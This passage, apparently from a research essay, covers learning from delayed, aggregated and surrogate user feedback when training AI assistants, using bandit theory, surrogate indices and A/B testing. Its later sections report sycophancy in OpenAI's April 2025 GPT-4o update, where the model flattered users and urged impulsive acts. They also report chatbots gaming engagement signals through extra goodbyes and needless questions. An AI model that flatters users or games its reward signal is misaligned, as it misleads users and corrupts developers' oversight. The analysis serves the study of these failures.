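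Simulated users can also make questions seem less useful than they are. If the simulated owner explains her payment policy in her first message, the assistant gains nothing by asking about it, but a real owner might not have mentioned it. Too much patience in simulated users therefore raises the credit for questions, while too much information lowers it, and a developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

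Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue for training on real users because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. But Cursor can't take a real user back to an earlier turn and try a different reply, so it gives up the direct comparison between replies that makes simulation attractive.

A developer can combine the two by estimating credit with simulated users, then checking a few of the estimates in randomized comparisons with real users. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating agents with simulated users for broad comparisons and with people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. None of the training studies above checked the credit for an individual reply this way.

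## What can be learned when feedback arrives late, summed and unlabelled?

A developer can choose which version of a model to run and for how long, even though it can't return a real user to an earlier turn. Suppose a company runs one version for all its users each day and records a single daily total of satisfaction. Today's total combines feedback on today's version with feedback on versions that ran earlier in the week, and the company can't tell how much came from each. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) formalized this problem in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* and found that a learner who controls the schedule can do almost as well as one who knows where each piece of feedback came from.

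### A bandit with mixed-up rewards

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of *K* options. Each pick earns a random reward between 0 and 1, and each option's average reward never changes. The learner doesn't know these averages at first, so it has to spend some picks on options that turn out to be worse. Regret is the reward it loses this way over *T* rounds:

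$$\mathfrak{R}_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{J_t}$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and *J*ₜ is the option picked in round *t*. If version A averages a reward of 0.6 a day and version B averages 0.5, running B for 30 days adds 3 to the regret.

In the usual bandit problem, the learner sees each reward at once. Here it sees only

$$X_t = \sum_{l=1}^{t} R_l\,\mathbb{I}\{l+\tau_l=t\}$$

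where *R*ₗ is the reward from round *l*, τₗ is its delay, and the last factor is 1 if that reward arrives in round *t* and 0 otherwise. The learner knows the total but not how many rewards it contains or which rounds produced them.

### Switching daily or monthly

Suppose each user's feedback on version A or B takes one to five days to arrive, with equal probability, for an average of three days. The company credits the feedback that arrives each day to the version running that day, and it has so many users that random noise hardly matters.

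If the company alternates daily, the feedback that arrives on one of A's days comes from one, two, three, four and five days earlier, when the versions were B, A, B, A and B. Three fifths of it belongs to B. The company therefore concludes that the worse version is better:

| Schedule | Apparent reward of A | Apparent reward of B | Apparent lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every day | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
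| Switch every 30 days | 0.59 | 0.51 | +0.08 |
| Switch every 30 days, ignore the first five | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

When each version runs for a month at a time, about three days' worth of B's feedback still arrives during A's month, and about three days' worth of A's feedback arrives after it ends. The error in A's monthly total is the average delay times the daily gap between the versions, or 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is only 0.01 a day over 30 days.

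Pike-Burke and colleagues remark that assigning credit "would be hopeless in a passive learning setting" without more information about how the data arose. In the daily schedule, for example, if delays ranged from two to four days instead of one to five, the average would still be three days, but A would appear to lead by 0.03. An analyst who had only the logs and the average delay therefore couldn't tell which version was better. The remark isn't a theorem, though, and if the company had switched versions at random, an analyst could relate each day's total to the versions that ran over the previous week.

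### Long stretches and a bridge

Pike-Burke and colleagues' algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it runs every remaining option for a long unbroken stretch and averages the feedback that has arrived during all of that option's stretches so far. It then drops any option whose average falls short of the best by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance starts at 0.5 and halves after every phase, while the total time spent on each remaining option grows to make the averages accurate enough for the finer comparison. In the fifth phase the tolerance is about 0.03, and by then the algorithm has almost certainly dropped the worse of two versions that earn 0.6 and 0.5.

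Between phases, the algorithm runs one surviving option for a bridge period and discards all the feedback that arrives. Without this period, feedback from before options were eliminated would arrive in the next phase, so the same rewards could influence both which options survived and how they scored afterwards. If delays have a known maximum, the bridge also ensures that any earlier feedback arriving in the new phase comes from an option still in contention.

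### What the missing labels cost

The table gives upper limits on regret, leaving out constant factors. E[τ] is the average delay.

| Feedback | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Immediate | √(KT log T) |
| Late, with labels | √(KT log T) + K E[τ] |
| Late, summed and unlabelled, with a known average delay and a known, moderate maximum | √(KT log K) + K E[τ] |
| Late, summed and unlabelled, with only the average delay known | √(KT log K) + K E[τ] log T |

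The change from log *T* to log *K* comes from the underlying algorithm and doesn't mean that losing the labels helps.

The square-root term comes from random noise, which forces any learner to try each option many times. Delay causes errors only at the edges of a stretch, so they affect the average less when stretches are longer. The errors also shrink from phase to phase because the surviving options have increasingly similar rewards. If their rewards differ by at most 1 in the first phase and this limit halves in each later phase, the combined error can't exceed twice the average delay, however many phases there are. To make the stretches long enough, the learner needs a value for the average delay.

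For two versions and an average delay of three rounds, the added term stays at 6 as the number of rounds increases from ten thousand to a million, while the noise term rises from about 118 to about 1,177. In simulations with options worth 0.5 and 0.6, the algorithm's regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of a method that had the labels. Labels therefore save a learner some rounds, but their advantage doesn't keep growing.

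### When one decision pays out repeatedly

A single decision can also have effects on several dates. A user may keep some code today, reuse it next week and renew a subscription next month. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues study this case in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2022), with each decision's loss spread over up to *d* further rounds. They let the losses change arbitrarily over time instead of assuming fixed averages.

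Their method keeps the same option for a block of at least 2*d* + 1 rounds and learns only from the last *d* + 1, when all the feedback that arrives comes from that option. If effects last up to five days, a block takes at least 11 days, and the method learns from only the last six. The method also randomizes when blocks end, so that no fixed pattern of losses can coincide with every switch.

Missing labels increase regret more in this setting. The lowest achievable regret over *T* rounds is about √((d+1)KT), compared with √((d+K)T) with labels. With ten options (*K* = 10) and effects lasting up to 30 rounds (*d* = 30), regret is about 2.8 times as high without labels. If the learner doesn't know *d*, the regret bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite grows as *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*.

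### One score per session

Within a session, a developer has more to go on, because the transcript records every reply and only the score is pooled. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimate each turn's reward by the kind of regression used in return decomposition. They also prove how fast a learner can improve if the score really is a sum. When the learner knows how one situation leads to another, its regret over *N* sessions is at most about

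$$S A H\sqrt{N}$$

where *S* is the number of possible situations, *A* the number of replies available in each, and *H* the number of turns. A learner can't lose more than *H* per session, so the guarantee has no force until *N* exceeds (*SA*)². With 100 situations and five replies in each, that takes about 250,000 sessions. For real conversations, which rarely repeat, a model would first have to group them into a few kinds.

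Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that asking users for several scores per session, rather than one, hardly helps when the scores are sums. More scores arrive, but each covers less of the session, and these effects roughly cancel out.

When the feedback is a thumbs up or down, however, collecting it more often can help a great deal. Du and colleagues assume that the chance of a thumbs-up follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* is the sum of the turn rewards. The curve is nearly flat when *x* is large, so improving one turn barely changes that chance. Suppose a session has five equal parts, each worth 1, and a better reply would add 0.5 to one of them. If the user rates the whole session, the better reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 99.3% to 99.6%. If the user rates each part separately and the same curve applies,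 it raises the chance for that part from 73% to 82%.

| Users give a thumb for | Approval before | Approval after | Ratings needed per group, by Lehr's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole session | 99.3% | 99.6% | About 12,400 |
| Each part | 73.1% | 81.8% | About 370 |

The benefit would be much smaller for a product with 70% approval, where the curve is still steep. Efroni and colleagues warn that extra requests may make users lose patience and become more negative about the product they are rating.

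Theoretical results on this question conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions. Du and colleagues assume that a fixed set of situations recurs and that errors in the score build up from small independent errors at each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, let every step have its own situations and let a score be wrong by as much as its whole range. Under these assumptions, the number of logged sessions a learner needs to come within a fixed distance of the best policy grows as *H*⁴, where *H* is the number of steps per session, compared with *H*³ when it sees a reward for every step. For a 64-turn session, the extra factor is 64. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let rewards shift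 arbitrarily between sessions and find that seeing only the total multiplies the lowest achievable regret by *H*.

The worst case in Ren and Xie's paper is a task that succeeds only if every turn is right. The number of sessions needed to come within 1/8 of the best success rate can then double with each added turn, and it exceeds 260,000 at 20 turns. If an assistant had an even chance of getting each of the 20 turns right, only about one session in a million would succeed, and it wouldn't be clear from the failures which turns were wrong. An assistant that got each turn right 95% of the time would succeed in 36% of sessions, so a good starting policy makes the problem much easier.

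Developers usually fit a reward model to the scores and then train the policy against it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that separating these steps can fail. If the reward model scores some replies wrongly, it can keep the policy from producing the sessions that would correct the error, and in the worst case no amount of further data helps. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of each action together.

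### Assigning users to versions

A company with many users can randomly assign each user to a version and record the assignment, instead of testing versions in month-long blocks. The company still has to wait for complaints and cancellations, but when one arrives, the user's account shows which version they had.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in a live product, describes testing every model update on users. Each version typically gets 10% of the traffic, and the developers compare users' engagement over a week. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving a chatbot's standing instructions, assigns versions by user ID and measures whether people return the next day. Both run the versions they compare at the same time, so a holiday affects each group equally.

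The label is reliable only if users keep their version until the feedback arrives. *SAGE* runs each test for about 48 hours and then reassigns everyone. If a user cancelled after a month of such tests, the cancellation could reflect 15 assignments. With its five-hour training cycle, Cursor could in principle expose a user to 144 versions of its coding model in the same month and still get only one late signal.

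Random assignment also links feedback to a whole version rather than to individual decisions. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft describes a test in which one group got both a new model and changes to how the editor shows its suggestions. Users in that group dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, though the result wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Because both changes were tested together, the result also can't show how much the model contributed. In another comparison, with the model held fixed, hiding suggestions that users had already ignored reduced dismissals by 22.40%.

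### Changes that look good alone

Testing changes one at a time can mislead a company that releases them together. Suppose one change makes an assistant start work without asking questions, and another shortens its summaries by leaving out its assumptions. Either change alone is harmless, because the assistant still asks about its assumptions or lists them, so users can correct any that are wrong. With both changes, users never learn what the assistant assumed. The table shows invented figures for the share of users who still subscribe after three months.

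| | Full summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions first | 80% | 81% |
| Starts at once | 82% | 74% |

The separate tests show gains of two points and one point, so the company might expect 83% from the combination, but it gets 74%. OpenAI suspected a similar effect in its 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

A factorial design tests every combination of the changes. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) gives the statistician Frank Yates's definition of an interaction as half the difference between a change's effect with the other change and its effect without it. Here, starting at once adds two points with full summaries and subtracts seven with short ones, so the interaction is −4.5 points. If Lehr's rule is extended to four groups, detecting that nine-point difference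 would take about 650 users per group, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 51,000 per group.

Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test one by one. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) notes that classical designs usually handle no more than four changes, and that larger ones rely on only a few effects being important. It takes less effort to run overlapping tests with independent random assignments, so that every combination occurs among the users. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, describes how LinkedIn uses such data to estimate the effect of releasing any combination.

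This method requires that one test not change who enters another. Hosseini reports a case where a change to one type of notification raised the share of users who entered a second notification test from 4% to 21%, so the users in the second test were no longer comparable.

Hosseini also cites evidence that most interactions between online experiments are small. That may not hold for language models, because two changes to a model's training affect the same replies. Testing combinations of training changes is also more expensive, because a company can switch an interface feature on or off for each user but has to train a separate model for every combination of training changes. At a minimum, it can test the complete update against the current version before releasing it.

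### Where real users differ

Pike-Burke and colleagues assume that each option's average reward stays the same. If option A runs in November and option B in December, a seasonal drop in satisfaction could make B look worse even if it is better. Testing both at once removes that problem, but the winner may still lose its advantage as users get used to it or start bringing harder tasks.

Users also remember earlier versions, so the reward for one version depends partly on those before it. The salon owner whose bookings collided might distrust the next version's plans even if they were good. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) states that when losses can depend on a learner's earlier choices, regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even without delay. The learner's average performance may then never approach the best possible.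 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allow for lasting effects, but only if the effects of separate decisions add together.

Pike-Burke and colleagues need to know the average delay, or an upper limit on it. They also assume that a reward's delay is unrelated to its size, which may be their least realistic assumption. A user can praise a confident summary within seconds, while a hidden fault in it may take months to cause trouble. Suppose a new version of the system raises satisfaction by 0.1 in the first week and lowers it by 0.3 two months later. A one-week test would favour the new version, however many users took part. Keeping each user on the same version for three months would reveal the loss, but the company would then have to wait three months for every result.

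## Which early measures can stand in for satisfaction that shows weeks later?

A company can avoid the three-month wait if something it observes in the first week predicts how users will feel in three months. This early measure is called a surrogate. Medical researchers use cholesterol this way because they can measure it long before patients develop heart disease. For an AI assistant, a thumbs-up, a kept edit or a return visit might stand in for a renewed subscription.

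An early measure can predict a later outcome without being a good surrogate for it. Users who give a thumbs-up may well renew more often than others, but a change that gets more thumbs-ups won't necessarily lead to more renewals.

### When a surrogate is valid

The standard condition, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is that a decision affects the late outcome only through the surrogate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as

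$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

where *A* is the decision, *Y* the late outcome, *S* the surrogate, and *X* whatever the developer knew about the user beforehand. Once we know *S* and *X*, learning which decision the assistant made should tell us nothing more about *Y*.

The salon owner's thumbs-up fails this test because the flawed plan led her to cancel by making bookings collide, not by affecting her thumbs-up. A trial booking for a date after the clock change would have been a better surrogate, but a developer would think to try one only if they suspected the date handling.

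A surrogate can also fail when something unobserved influences both the early measure and the late outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, people with more free time might use an assistant more in their first week and also keep their subscriptions longer. Daily reminders would raise first-week use without giving anyone more free time, so a forecast based on that use would overestimate renewals.

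### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures every way a decision can matter. Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed the surrogate index, which combines many early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. The developer first uses old records that include the late outcome to learn how it depends on the early measures. The developer then runs a short experiment and compares the average predicted outcome for each version.

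Suppose a company records whether users still have the assistant's code after a week and whether they return in the second week. These figures are invented:

| Early behaviour | Still subscribed after three months, in old records | Share of users, current version | Share of users, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the code and returned | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Kept the code only | 70% | 20% | 20% |
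| Returned only | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Predicted retention | | 68% | 72.5% |

The index predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points after two weeks. By Lehr's rule, detecting this gain takes about 370 users per version with the index, compared with about 1,650 if the company waits to count actual subscriptions. The index needs fewer users because its predictions vary less from user to user than the outcomes do.

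That extra precision can be misleading. The calculation assumes that Prentice's condition holds and that early behaviour has the same relationship to retention in the experiment as in the old records. The margin of error doesn't include the risk that either assumption is wrong.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on the full 18 months. A policy that maximized revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. The index-based policy performed much like one trained on the real outcome, but the comparison had too little data to rule out a meaningful difference.

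### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a surrogate that goes along with the late outcome and still make the late outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more confident summaries and stops mentioning what it hasn't tested:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up in the first week | 60% | 75% |
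| Three-month retention among those users | 80% | 70% |
| Three-month retention among everyone else | 50% | 40% |
| Three-month retention overall | 68% | 62.5% |

Under both versions, users who give a thumbs-up are 30 points more likely to stay. The new version gets more thumbs-ups, but its hidden faults lower retention by 10 points among users whether or not they give one. An index trained on the current version would predict that retention rises by 4.5 points to 72.5%, when it actually falls by 5.5 points.

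### How often early and late results disagree

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction between the short and long run. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment where a statistically significant result had reversed. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

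The Netflix figure depends partly on how many of the changes were worth launching. If only 10% were, a rule that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time. Even so, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Netflix's own study, concludes that the benefit of running more tests outweighs the loss of reliability. That reasoning suits a company that has many small changes to try and where one wrong launch does little harm.

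The participants also agreed that the early value of the outcome itself is a simple surrogate that is often hard to beat. For example, visits this week can be used to predict visits in six months. This approach doesn't work well for monthly subscriptions, because many users won't have to decide whether to renew during a two-week test.

Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of what people saw. Sigerson and colleagues collect several examples:

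| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality checks from its ranking for some users | Slightly more activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
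| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More effort spent rewording searches | Less frequent visits |

Training a language model changes the quality of its replies, so these cases are probably a better guide than Netflix's average test. Reversals may also be more common than the workshop's participants believed, because companies usually stop tests with very bad early results, and few run enough long experiments to find out how often the early result was wrong.

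### Learning to ignore advertisements

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google's advertising team found a way to measure changes in users over several months. They wanted to know whether seeing poor ads teaches people to ignore all ads. A long experiment alone can't answer this, because showing more ads immediately changes the number of clicks, and that effect varies with the season and with other updates, which can hide a slower change in the users.

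The team first tried showing both groups the same ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had experienced during the experiment. But this meant waiting months for a result, so the team added a second test group, chosen afresh daily from people who normally saw the ordinary page. Each day, this group saw the same ads as the long-term test group, but only the long-term group was used to them. By comparing the two groups, the team could watch users' habits change, quickly at first and then more slowly.

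People who had seen better ads became more willing to click, so Hohnhold and colleagues could use ad quality as a surrogate for users' later behaviour. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business. Their model was based on few data points, since each one took about three months to collect, and it was much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design.

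A developer could run the same comparison with an assistant. If users who have had a new version for three months check its code more carefully than people trying it for one day, something about the longer experience has made them more cautious. Their projects would also contain three months of code from the new version, so the comparison would combine lost trust with the trouble caused by old faults, and a developer would want to know about both.

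Three months may still be too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite an advertising experiment at the internet radio service Pandora in which some effects after a year were more than double those after two months. Statistical estimates of the long-term effects that didn't use the random assignment were often biased, and sometimes had the wrong direction.

### Predicting two months of listening

Spotify has used a late outcome to choose what to recommend. Its older podcast recommendations favoured shows that people were likely to start. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a system that also considers how much people will listen afterwards. The score for recommending a show to a user is

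$$P(\text{starts the show}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{days of listening in the next 60} \mid \text{starts}]$$

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and three expected days of listening scores 0.30. Another with a 6% chance and six expected days scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer people will try it. In a one-week test in twelve markets, median listening over 60 days was more than 80% higher than with the older approach, but first listens fell.

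This method needs 60 days of data, which a new podcast doesn't have. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, found that much less data is enough for a show with many listeners. They learned the usual pattern of listening from 200 podcasts and tested their predictions on 200 others. Data from the first eight days accounted for half of the variation between shows in long-term listening, and data from the first month for 95%.

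Suppose listeners to a typical show return on 1.5 of the first eight days and on two later days, for a total of 3.5. Listeners to a new show return on two of the first eight days. If each extra early day usually comes with 0.8 extra later days, the forecast for the new show is 2 early days plus 2.4 later days, or 4.4 in total. If the new show has few listeners, half of the early difference might be luck, and removing that half would lower the forecast to 1.75 + 2.2 = 3.95. The forecast depends less on the typical show as more data on the new one arrives.

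In simulations, this method did almost as well as one given all 60 days of data immediately. A learner that used only whether people returned on the second day did equally well for about a month, but then settled on mediocre shows.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of this work, reports a two-month test on Spotify with hundreds of millions of users. The control group's system could learn only from complete 60-day records. With the forecasts, recommendations of recently released shows led to nearly 30% more first listens and over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, listening minutes rose by over 10%, but first listens fell slightly.

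These results are strong evidence that a company doesn't have to wait for the whole outcome. But Spotify's early measure was part of its late one, since each day of listening in the first week counts towards the 60-day total. Most developers of assistants don't have this advantage. A thumbs-up isn't part of a subscription, so an increase in thumbs-up ratings doesn't guarantee an increase in subscriptions.

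### Users who haven't cancelled yet

Spotify's forecasts treat days that haven't happened yet as unknown. Developers need to treat future cancellations as unknown too. If a user signed up last week and hasn't cancelled, it's too early to count that user as a success.

Olivier Chapelle addressed the reverse problem in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014). Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later, so a click without a purchase isn't yet a failure. His method estimates both the chance of a purchase and the time it takes. Applied to subscriptions, with a chance *p* that a user will eventually cancel and an average delay of *m* days, the chance that the user is still subscribed after *t* days is

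$$1 - p + p\,e^{-t/m}$$

The first part, 1 − *p*, covers users who will never cancel, and the rest covers those who will but haven't yet. If 30% of users eventually cancel, after an average of 60 days, the figures are:

| Days since signing up | Have cancelled | Chance that a remaining user will cancel later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 28% |
| 30 | 12% | 21% |
| 60 | 19% | 14% |
| 180 | 29% | 2% |

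A company that compared a month-old version with a six-month-old one would see cancellation rates of 12% and 29%, even if users liked both equally. A reward model trained on these records would learn to score the newer version's behavior higher. The simplest remedy is to compare users after the same number of days, which means discarding the most recent users. Chapelle's approach keeps them by estimating how many will cancel later.

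That estimate depends on getting the delay right. A 12% cancellation rate after 30 days fits the example above, but it also fits a product that 60% of users will eventually leave, after about 137 days on average. The timing of cancellations within the first month gives some indication of which is true, unless the faults haven't appeared yet, as with code that works until the clocks change.

### Rewarding predicted satisfaction

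Another way to improve an early measure is to ask people how satisfied they are. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than two million interactions that users had rated in surveys on a large recommendation platform. People who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. But users answered only about 2% of the surveys, and there were thousands of interactions for each rating.

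The researchers filled in the missing ratings by training a network to predict how each user would have rated each item, a step called imputation. The recommender's reward then combined the predicted rating with what the user did. If a user watches 90% of each of two videos, with predicted ratings of 4.5 and 2 out of 5, a reward based on viewing alone would be 0.9 for both. Multiplying 0.9 by the predicted rating divided by 5 gives 0.81 for the first video and 0.36 for the second.

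In live tests, this reward increased satisfying experiences and reduced unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although the reward didn't include either. The researchers call their method reward shaping, but they intended it to change which policy is best, whereas potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

The surveys asked about items people had recently seen, so the predictions are of early satisfaction and can't reflect faults that users haven't noticed yet. The 2% who respond may also differ from everyone else.

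Users' own predictions of whether they will return can also serve as an early measure. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people who had just seen a video how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better predictors of next-day return than likes, or than answers about whether a video matched people's interests or was worth their time. Using predicted answers to adjust rankings improved retention in a 14-day test. The test doesn't show whether the answers would predict retention after three months, by which time people may have learned things they didn't know when they answered.

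### From a catalogue to a chatbot

Spotify could predict a podcast's future because even the least popular show in its data had about 2,400 listeners. But a chatbot rarely writes the same long reply twice, so a developer has to estimate the late effects of broad kinds of reply, such as clarifying questions, or of whole versions of the model.

Whole versions are easier to test but give few examples to learn from. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning a surrogate index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures. For an index with ten measures, running ten three-month experiments one after another would take two and a half years, and the models would be obsolete by the end. Running them in parallel would mean keeping several outdated versions in service. The workshop's participants also warned that an index learned from one kind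 of change, such as notifications, can be very misleading for another.

A chatbot also has more ways to exploit a surrogate than a recommender does. Spotify's recommender can choose a different podcast but can't rewrite one to make more people return on the second day, whereas a language model can change every sentence it produces. Training will reinforce whatever wording raises the reward, as it did with the goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. One workshop participant gave a similar example from ordinary software. Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but that connection will break if a team starts sending notifications every seven days.

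A surrogate that worked well for comparing past models may stop predicting later satisfaction once a developer trains on it. A developer can check for this by keeping some users on the old version and others on the new one until the late outcome arrives, then seeing whether the surrogate predicted the difference in that outcome. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few such experiments very valuable.

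The alternative is to train on retention itself. Han and colleagues mention next-day return as one possible training signal, but caution that retention is much harder to model than a reaction to one reply. They used retention to help choose a signal, then trained on hearts. *SAGE* used next-day returns to compare sets of instructions for a chatbot. In both cases, retention was used to help choose between a few options, which requires far less data than assigning credit to individual replies. Even when comparing whole versions, detecting a rise in three-month retention from 70% to 71% takes about 33,000 users per group.

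### Does staying mean being satisfied?

People may also keep using a product for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction. Spotify's researchers say they aim to encourage "item-level listening habits", and their reward counts days of listening. A listener may value such a habit, but the count doesn't measure whether they do. Users of an assistant may stay because their employer pays, because moving their projects would be tedious, or because they have come to depend on it. Other users leave even though they are satisfied. If the booking page had worked, the salon owner might still have cancelled because the job was done.

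Retention still provides information that early activity doesn't. When Bing's results got worse, users searched more, which could have looked like enthusiasm, but they gradually came back less often. Retention works best as a measure of satisfaction when people can recognize poor quality and easily go elsewhere. It is less convincing for a companion chatbot, where attachment could keep people returning whether or not the conversations are good for them.

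A fall in retention is a useful warning, but developers need other evidence before they reward a rise. Suppose two new versions of an assistant both raise three-month retention from 70% to 74%. With the first, users finish 12 tasks a month instead of 10 in the same number of sessions. With the second, they still finish 10 tasks but need 30% more sessions. A reward based on retention would be the same for both, even though the first version has probably become more useful and the second may only have become more habit-forming.

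## What happens when models are trained on approval given in the moment?

Rewarding retention gives hidden faults some time to appear. Thumbs, hearts and end-of-session ratings arrive sooner, which leaves less time for this, and training on them can go wrong in two ways. Even when approval is a sound guide to quality, training can reward a decision that didn't earn it (wrong credit). Training can also correctly identify what earned the approval when that approval was a poor guide to what was good for the user (wrong target).

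The salon session had both faults, wrong credit and a wrong target. Perfect credit for the thumbs-up would lower the flawed plan's advantage from +0.3 to zero. The friendly summary's advantage would fall only to +0.05, so the assistant would still learn to omit the warning about untested dates, even though leaving it out made a cancellation more likely. That credit would be accurate, because the owner was more likely to approve without the warning. Dividing or replaying a session can correct the credit but not the target, and it may teach the model more precisely what pleases people.

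We can tell the faults apart by asking whether a model would still learn the bad habit if training credited each rating to exactly the behavior that caused it. Meta's chatbot would probably have added few extra goodbyes, but Cursor's Composer would still have asked too many questions, because asking did avoid a penalty.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

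OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

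Some invented scores show how changes that are harmless alone could do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and memory helps the model tailor its praise:

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up without memory | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up with memory | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with 35% weight on thumbs, without memory | 0.63 | 0.605 |
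| Total with 35% weight on thumbs, with memory | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Training favours flattery when memory and the thumbs signal are combined. With memory alone, the main reward still favours the candid reply, and with the thumbs signal alone, the candid reply keeps a narrow lead.

OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later reported stronger evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models, and putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

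OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The model generally did well on automatic tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. These tests relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they largely measured the same approval the model had just been trained to get. Good results could therefore show that the training had worked without showing that it had the right goal.

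Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impressions. The company says that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, however, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

That account summarizes *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In the Khaleej Times reprint, four employees say that users given this version were also more likely to come back daily. If so, a reward based on next-day returns would have favoured the same version.

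OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates.

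OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than how long they stay. But OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly and monthly as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and daily returns had reportedly been higher for the April version.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the training target was wrong, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply. Training may also have credited the wrong replies, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply can reflect the conversation before it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it assigned these ratings to replies, or how much each change contributed.

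Some people remained loyal to GPT-4o after the rollback. When OpenAI announced it would retire the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Their approval had lasted far longer than a single chat, so it can't have been just a passing reaction, but it doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

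### Learning whom to manipulate

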